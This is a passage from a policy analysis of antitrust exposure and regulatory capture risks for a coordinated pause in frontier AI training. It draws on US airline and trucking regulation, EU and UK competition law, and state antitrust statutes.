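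The Board did not control airlines that flew only within one state, so economists could compare their fares with the Board's. Michael Levine, a law professor, found that a California airline charged $22.50 to fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while the Board's fare was $44.00. *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, used the California airlines' experience to estimate that national fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22 to 52 percent higher than they would have been with less regulation. It put the cost to passengers at $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The auditors warned that the estimate was rough, and that cheaper flights would have been more crowded and sometimes less frequent.

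The Board's fares cost passengers a great deal but did not give the airlines consistently high profits. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) explains that because the airlines could not compete on price, they competed by flying newer planes more often, which left more seats empty. Between 1954 and about 1965, the California airlines usually filled over 70 percent of their seats, and the large interstate airlines filled far fewer. Higher wages also absorbed some of the fare revenue.

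In 1973 the Board approved an agreement that resembles a coordinated pause. During that autumn's fuel shortage, American, United and TWA agreed to cut flights on 20 routes for six months. They applied on October 23, outsiders had until October 29 to comment, and the Board approved the cuts on October 31. The Justice and Transportation Departments had objected. Braniff, a smaller airline, had also objected because it feared that its rivals would use the fuel they saved to compete harder on other routes. A small AI lab could make the same complaint about a halt in training, because the companies that halted could use their idle chips to serve more customers with their existing models.

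The cuts expired in April 1974. In July, after the Arab oil embargo had ended, the Board approved nearly identical ones by three votes to two. It also used the fuel shortage to justify cuts on four routes, though the same airlines had first sought those cuts in May 1973 for unrelated economic reasons.

The Justice Department sued, and in *U.S. v. C. A. B.* (1975) the D.C. Circuit accepted the October approval because of the emergency but struck down the July one. The Board had held no hearing and run no experiment to find out whether competing airlines would waste fuel, and its record contained "little more than speculation". By the time the court ruled, the Board had extended the cuts again, to June 1975.

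Carpenter and Moss think the Board comes closest to meeting their test, but they say that even in its case, proof that the airlines caused its policies "remains elusive". The Board eventually concluded that its system no longer served the public and asked Congress for more competition.

### How AI companies could capture a certifier

A tester that embarrasses a company this year will need access to that company's next model a year later. The certifier would also depend on the companies' engineers to explain the model, set up the tests and interpret the computing records. It might gradually come to accept whatever evidence the companies find convenient to supply. This would be corrosive capture, and it could happen without any company making a threat.

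**Staff.** Many of the people who can test frontier models have worked at the AI companies, as CAISI's former director Collin Burns had, or could move there for higher pay. Officials may go easy on a future employer, or share their former colleagues' assumptions, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left for a job at Comcast four months after voting to let it buy NBCUniversal. Carpenter and Moss list her move among cases where capture is plausible but, they warn, far from proved. Banning anyone who had worked at an AI company would exclude too many good testers. Congress could instead bar staff from handling a former employer's application, and make them wait two years before joining a company whose agreement they had reviewed.

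If the certifier demanded tests that only a large company could afford, small labs could not get certificates of their own. They would also suffer if they had to meet the agreement's standards to do business, for example because customers or insurers insisted on it.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller argues that Anthropic would benefit from the regulation it requests. He says only rich companies could afford independent testing, and a ten-person start-up could not staff a compliance program. He compares this to letting brand-name drug makers write the approval rules for generics.

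Replying to the investor Gavin Baker on X, Amodei gave examples of Anthropic proposals that spare smaller companies. California's SB 53, an AI safety law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The testing Anthropic has urged CAISI and the White House to adopt would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He said Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow only the best models and let everyone else catch up.

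Amodei has the better argument about start-ups, since Miller's ten-person company would be exempt. His reply is weaker for a lab that has just crossed a threshold, the kind most likely to challenge the leaders. It is also weaker for open-weight developers. They cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they may find it harder to satisfy a regulator.

Anthropic's support for testing does not prove that it wants a barrier to entry. Large companies stopped seeking changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they complied with it, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they wanted such a barrier. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the rule survived.

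The trucking study gives some support to FTC chairman Ferguson's suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. According to the FTC's summary, rates rose most in states that combined limits on new companies with either strict rate regulation or antitrust immunity. If some labs agreed to a halt and the certifier then imposed it on other labs, that would be a similar combination.

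Amodei also supports an idea from Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis for an AI body similar to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA and hold some seats on its board. Like the rate bureaus, it is a private body under federal supervision. Such a body might test models well, but it should not certify agreements among the companies that fund it.

### One industry or the whole economy

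A new AI regulator would face a greater risk of capture than the Antitrust Division or the FTC. It would deal with the same few companies every week. Perhaps half a dozen companies build the most capable American models, fewer than the 11 large airlines the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated in 1974. The regulator's staff would also have few other places to use their skills, whereas an antitrust lawyer can move from an AI case to one about hospitals and later join a firm with clients in many industries.

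The record fits this view. The Justice Department opposed the airlines' cuts and the truckers' immunity, and the FTC sent at least 17 submissions supporting trucking deregulation, mostly to state governments. The Justice Department also predicted the fare increases in Hawaii. But it was a specialized agency, the Surface Transportation Board, that ended the truckers' immunity. The Board, which replaced the ICC, withdrew approval from the last 11 truck bureaus in May 2007, according to MHL News' *Bye Bye Bureaus* (2007).

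Congress had by then told that board to promote competition. An AI regulator with similar instructions might resist capture better than the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose statute also told it to develop the airline industry. The Commerce Department deals with the whole economy, but its job is to promote American business.

### Hearings, expiry dates and an outside advocate

A hearing lets excluded rivals and customers present evidence that the applicants leave out. But an agency can listen and then ignore them, as the Board did with Braniff. Courts may also excuse an agency from holding a full hearing in an emergency. In the D.C. Circuit's *Air Line Pilots Association, International*, the pilots' union argued unsuccessfully that the Board needed to hold a full hearing before it temporarily approved the cuts on four routes. If a 30-day certificate allowed AI companies to halt immediately,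 the certifier could use that month to hear outsiders and respond to them before granting any extension.

Expiry dates help only if the agency lets agreements expire. The airlines' six-month cuts were still running after almost 18 months. The law required a review of truck bureaus every five years, but *Motor Carrier Bureaus* (Dixon, 2004) explained that an agreement would continue unless the board decided otherwise. The review that began in December 2004 did end the immunity, but the board took more than two years to decide, and the protection lasted until January 2008. A six-month AI certificate would avoid that delay only if it lapsed automatically.

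An outside advocate for competition needs the right to go to court. The Justice Department lost twice before the Civil Aeronautics Board and then won in court. In trucking, it asked the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1989 to end immunity for one rate bureau's general rate increases, and the bureaus kept their immunity for another 18 years. The Department might be less useful as an advocate now. The Board was independent of the President in 1973, but today he could tell the Department not to sue another agency. Congress could give the role to state attorneys general, who do not work for the President, and let them see the companies' evidence under a secrecy order.

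Even with all three remedies, regulating joint conduct is hard. Leone's *STB Ends Antitrust Immunity for Trucking Rate Bureaus* reports that in 2007 the Surface Transportation Board called ending immunity a "more direct approach" than supervising the bureaus. A spokesman for one bureau, who may well have been sincere, said it had "done things right for 50 years" and had included shippers and the press.

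### Early signs of capture

Carpenter and Moss's test requires a standard for judging later decisions. The certifier should therefore publish, before its first case, which dangers justify a halt, what evidence it will accept and how much harm to customers it will allow. Otherwise nobody could later show that its decisions had shifted in the companies' favor.

If the certifier renewed an exemption for a new reason, that would be an early warning that it may be starting to serve the companies. The Board made a similar change when it switched its justification for four routes from economics to a fuel shortage. Suppose the companies' safeguards against biological weapons passed the evaluator's tests, and the certifier then extended the halt because of self-improving AI. The new danger might be real, but Congress should ask who raised it first. If the companies did, and the certifier copied its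 finding from their draft, that would be evidence of the deliberate action that the test requires.

A high approval rate would show much less, because companies may not bother to submit weak applications. Profits could also mislead, as they did with the airlines. The certifier should instead compare the companies' prices with those of labs outside the agreement, as economists used the California airlines for comparison. If the three companies' subscribers paid more than a fourth lab's customers for an equally good model, and the gap grew with each renewal, Congress would have evidence of harm within a year or two.

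## What a US certificate cannot protect against: foreign and state competition law

Even a certifier that resisted pressure from both the White House and the industry could protect companies only from suits under American law. The leading AI companies sell the same models around the world, and more than 100 countries have their own competition laws. Most American states also have antitrust laws, and Congress would have to word an exemption carefully to override them.

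### European law and agreements made elsewhere

Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member countries and that have the object or effect of restricting competition within the EU. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a coordinated pause quite well. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $5 billion, about seven times the $720 million award in the earlier American class action example, though fines are usually well below the maximum.

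The United Kingdom kept almost the same rule when it left the EU. The rule is called the Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act, and fines have the same 10 percent limit. Since January 2025, the prohibition has applied even to agreements made and carried out abroad, if they are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the UK. The European Court of Justice accepted a similar test in a 2017 case about Intel. A halt that kept new models from British and French subscribers would probably meet both tests, even if all the training took place in American data centers.

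The Commission has already punished rivals for holding back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler reported the agreement and paid nothing. AI companies would answer that a halt holds back a dangerous product, not a cleaner one as the carmakers' agreement did. That could help them justify the halt, but they would still have limited technical development.

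European customers can also sue, and they pay for the same products as the American subscribers who sued in September. In Britain, one person can sue on behalf of every affected customer who does not opt out. European courts do not triple damages, but a British tribunal held in October 2025 that Apple had overcharged App Store customers, with damages of up to £1.5 billion.

### The wood pulp exporters

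American companies have already tried to use a US antitrust exemption as a defense in Europe. In the 1970s, European paper makers bought most of their wood pulp from producers in Canada, the United States, Sweden and Finland. In December 1984, the European Commission found that 40 producers and three trade associations had coordinated prices, and it fined 36 of them between 50,000 and 500,000 ECU, the unit that preceded the euro. Most of the American producers in the case belonged to KEA, an export association with US antitrust immunity under the Webb-Pomerene Act. KEA's pulp group could agree on prices at its meetings, and a unanimous vote also bound absent members.

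In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*, the producers asked the European Court of Justice to annul the decision, arguing that Europe had no authority over agreements made elsewhere. The Court rejected that argument. It reasoned that if jurisdiction depended on where companies formed an agreement, they would have "an easy means of evading" competition law. The Court therefore looked at where the producers had implemented their agreement. They had implemented it in Europe by selling to European buyers at coordinated prices, and it made no difference whether they sold directly or through agents.

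KEA's members also claimed that Europe was interfering with the US export policy behind the Webb-Pomerene Act. They relied on a rule of international law that two countries must each use their powers with moderation when they give someone contradictory orders. The Court did not decide whether such a rule exists, because it found no contradiction. The Act "merely exempts" export cartels from American antitrust law and does not require anyone to form one. The exporters could have obeyed both legal systems by setting their prices independently. The Court also noted that the US authorities had raised no objection when the Commission consulted them.

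The Court did annul the decision against KEA itself because the association had played no separate role in carrying out its members' agreements. Five years later, the European Court of Justice's *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993) annulled most of the other findings, holding that similar prices prove collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation. But it upheld the finding that KEA's members had coordinated their announced prices and exchanged price information. The Commission had not fined them for this because no earlier case had involved the Webb-Pomerene Act and because it accepted that they had not known they were breaking European law. AI companies with a US certificate could hardly use that excuse now.

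The US government could not easily object to this reasoning, because American courts use it too. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law allowed the conduct they were being sued for in the United States. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because British law did not require that conduct.

### When a government order might be a defense

A certificate for an AI halt would permit the halt without requiring it, so *Wood Pulp* suggests it would be no defense in Europe. A US order to stop training would give the companies a better argument, because a company that obeys an order has not chosen to agree with anyone. The Court of Justice held in *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that Article 101 does not apply when national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. But that case concerned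 French law, so the companies would have to persuade a European court to treat a US order the same way.

The defense would cover only what the order required. If the government ordered the three companies in the running example to stop training above a set amount of compute, and they also agreed to hold back a finished model, the defense would not cover that agreement. Location matters too, because European judges are more likely to respect an American order about data centers in Texas than one about what a company may sell in Paris.

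A court may also doubt a foreign government's account of its own law. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices. China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required the companies to coordinate. The trial judge did not accept this, and in 2013 the buyers won a judgment of about $147 million. In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), the Supreme Court held that judges should consider such a statement respectfully but need not accept it. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2021, 16 years after the buyers sued, partly because it believed the ministry.

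Congress could try to combine the two approaches by letting companies apply for an order instead of a certificate. The Commission would then probably ask who wrote the order, whether the companies could have refused it, and whether they could end it whenever they liked. If the government had simply signed the companies' own draft, the order would look much like a certificate.

### Whether a halt could qualify for Europe's own exemption

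European law has an exemption of its own. Under Article 101(3), an agreement that restricts competition is lawful if the companies prove all of the following:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

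The UK has essentially the same conditions. The companies would probably have no other justification. The EU Court of Justice has let some professional and sporting rules stand because they served a public interest, but in December 2023 it ruled that agreements whose object is to restrict competition cannot be justified this way. A pact to limit output is likely to be such an agreement.

The most helpful precedent for AI companies is the European Commission's 1999 *CECED* decision. Washing machine makers that supplied nearly all of Europe had agreed to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient machines. The Commission exempted the agreement, counting the benefit of less pollution to society as a whole, which it put at more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines. But customers could still buy a better washing machine, while subscribers during an AI halt would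 have to keep an older model. The Commission could also calculate how much electricity the new machines would save, whereas nobody can calculate with similar confidence how far a halt would lower the chance of a biological attack.

American makers of soda ash, a raw material for glass, were less successful. Six of them had formed a Webb-Pomerene association called Ansac, and in December 1988 they asked the European Commission to clear a plan to sell in Europe only through Ansac. *Commission Decision of 19 December 1990* (1991) refused and barred them from carrying out the plan. Ansac had argued that its natural soda ash was purer than the European product and better for the environment. The Commission did not dispute this, but replied that the environmental benefit came from the product, not from selling it jointly, since each company could sell it alone. The Commission had repeatedly offered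 to look favorably on joint storage and transport, but the companies would not limit themselves to that.

AI companies could answer the Commission's main objection better than Ansac did. They would have to show that the gain in safety depends on halting together, and a lab that halts alone does lose ground to its rivals. Their agreement might also meet the second condition more easily than many environmental agreements do. The Commission's 2023 guidelines count benefits to society at large if the customers harmed by the agreement are largely among the people who benefit. AI subscribers would benefit from a lower risk of biological attack because they are as exposed to one as the people around them.

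The third condition would be harder to meet. The Commission would probably ask whether the companies could share test results and safeguards instead, or whether the second company could finish its model and hold back only the release. On the fourth condition, the companies could argue that they still compete on price and with their existing models. That argument is weaker if the three companies supply most European users and the fourth lab is small.

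Ansac left Europe out of its agreement while the Commission considered the request, an option the AI companies would lack. Companies that halt training cannot exclude Europe, because the model would be unavailable everywhere. Companies that only delay a release could still sell the model in Europe, but anyone there could then misuse it.

### Asking Brussels and London in advance

Until 2004, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask for an individual exemption, as Ansac did. The EU then abolished that system, and companies must now judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify for exemption. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that "Europe has no waiver to grant" and that the only soft safe harbor the Commission has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. As of September 12, no company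 had asked the Commission to clear a slowdown.

Companies can still ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter if their question is new. Such a letter doesn't bind courts, but the Commission has said it will ordinarily not fine a company that relied on one in good faith. The Commission can act quickly when it wants to. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it gave an association of generic drug makers a comfort letter so that they could coordinate production of hospital medicines, though the aim was to increase supply, not to limit it.

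The Commission also has a formal power to declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. It has apparently never used this power, and companies have no right to request a declaration. According to the European Commission's *Newsroom*, the Commission is revising the regulation that grants this power, partly to keep up with digital markets. It could use the revision to propose a faster procedure for emergencies.

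In Britain, a minister can exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition by order if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Unlike a guidance letter, an order also protects companies in British courts. Ministers used this power in March 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces Britain's competition law, gives informal views on some agreements, and since 2023 it has invited companies to ask about environmental ones. It has no comparable program for AI safety.

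The three companies in the example should ask all of these authorities well before any model fails a test. They could submit the same text in Washington, Brussels and London. If the Commission objected to one clause, they could change it in all three submissions before any company had halted.

The EU could also use its AI Act, which lets the Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. If the Commission ordered each company to keep a particular model off the European market, the companies would not need an agreement about sales there. But these orders would not cover a halt in American training runs.

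### What European officials said in September 2026

Two days after Amodei's essay, Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition, said the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026). Her remark suggests that she would not set European law aside for a US certificate, although she was not talking about a slowdown.

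Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was much friendlier to the companies. In her State of the Union speech on September 16, she said the EU would arrange a discussion with the major labs about how public authorities can support their efforts to "pace the frontier". She argued that if the people building the technology think it is time to slow down, Europe should think so too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, notes that she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. Von der Leyen also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

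The next day Ribera spoke at a conference in New York and called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable". Law360 reported her view that competition in AI reduces risk, which is nearly the opposite of the argument for a pause. Commissioners take antitrust decisions together, so neither Ribera nor von der Leyen could decide the matter alone.

The companies should not treat von der Leyen's invitation as legal protection. Around 2000, Ireland had far more beef-processing capacity than it needed, and a government task force supported a plan to reduce it. The largest processors agreed to cut capacity by about a quarter, and those that stayed open would pay those that closed. The Court of Justice held in *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008) that the agreement had the object of restricting competition, even if the processors sincerely wanted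 to rescue their industry. The Irish courts still had to decide whether it qualified for an exemption under Article 101(3), and the processors eventually abandoned the plan. A meeting in Brussels could help the AI companies only if it led to a guidance letter or an order.

### State antitrust law

The companies could also be sued under state antitrust law. California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, lets private plaintiffs recover triple damages, as federal law does. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not displace such statutes, even when they allow suits that federal law forbids. If Congress exempted a certified halt only from the Sherman Act, subscribers could still bring the same claim under the Cartwright Act.

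Congress can expressly override state law. If it doesn't, judges generally ask whether a company can obey both federal and state law, and whether the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The AI companies could obey both by not halting, just as the pulp exporters could have obeyed both by competing. They would therefore have to argue that a state suit obstructs the federal exemption. That argument is stronger if a federal agency has examined and approved the particular halt than if the companies only filed a notice.

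Even a federal agency's approval may not block claims under state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost an arm after an injection sued the drug's maker under Vermont law for failing to warn her properly. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the warning label, but the Supreme Court upheld her damages award.

The Schiff-Banks bill is meant to address state law through its definition of "antitrust laws", which it borrows from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That definition covers the main federal antitrust statutes, the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust laws to the extent they are consistent with the federal ones. The U.S. Senate text adds that the laws "are consistent to the extent they do not conflict".

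The sponsors presumably wanted to exempt companies from state antitrust law in general, and the wording should work for a state statute that closely follows the Sherman Act. It may not work for a stricter state law that prohibits a form of cooperation federal law allows. A plaintiff could argue that such a law conflicts with federal law, so the definition excludes it and the exemption does not apply. The companies would reply that a state law in conflict with federal law has no force. They might well win, but only after the kind of litigation that an exemption should prevent.

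The definition also mentions only antitrust laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair business practices more broadly, and lawyers often add a claim under it to an antitrust complaint. Congress could avoid both problems by protecting certified conduct from any state law "to the extent that it would prohibit or penalize" that conduct as a restraint of competition.

Such a clause would also prevent enforcement by state attorneys general, the only public enforcers outside the President's control. Congress could bar state suits for damages over certified conduct but still let attorneys general ask a federal court to cancel the certificate. A company that halted in good faith would then owe no damages for the period before the court ruled.

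### Which candidate has useful contacts abroad

In the pulp case, the Commission consulted the American authorities and heard no objection. If it investigated a certified AI halt, it would probably consult them again, and the certifier's standing with European officials could affect the result.

The Justice Department and the FTC have the best contacts with foreign competition enforcers. A 1991 agreement commits them and the European Commission to consider each other's important interests, and all three belong to the International Competition Network. In July 2024 they and the UK's CMA issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI, as Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* recounts. An official at the Antitrust Division could call a counterpart in Brussels and explain how the Division had measured the harm to customers. But the Commission would also ask whether the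 AI danger was real, and the Division would have to rely on someone else to answer. Brussels and London are also likely to compare their conclusions, because the EU and the UK signed a competition cooperation agreement in early 2026.

**CAISI** has the contacts to answer the question about danger. In November 2024 its predecessor helped launch an international network of government AI institutes that includes Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Commission. The American and British institutes also tested some models together that year. If Britain's AI Security Institute repeated a failed test and got the same result, the three companies would have much better evidence for the first condition of Article 101(3). The Commission's AI Office could examine that evidence and advise its competition officials.

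European officials may still suspect that CAISI's findings serve American companies, given its duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation and its unpublished evaluations. It also has little experience with competition authorities. A certificate signed by both the Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General would let each office use its existing contacts.

A **new AI regulator** would start with neither set of contacts. It could join the network of AI institutes fairly quickly and might get on well with the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act, because their work would be similar to its own. Competition authorities would take longer to win over, unless the regulator hired people they already knew from the Antitrust Division or the FTC.

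A **national security body** has close ties to allied governments but few to competition enforcers. The NSA shares intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand under arrangements that date from the 1940s. That could help in Britain, where a minister who had seen the intelligence could exclude the halt from the Chapter I prohibition. It would help much less with the European Commission, which is not part of that group. The companies would have to prove to the Commission's competition officials that the halt was indispensable, and they could not do so with a classified annex that American law forbade them to show.
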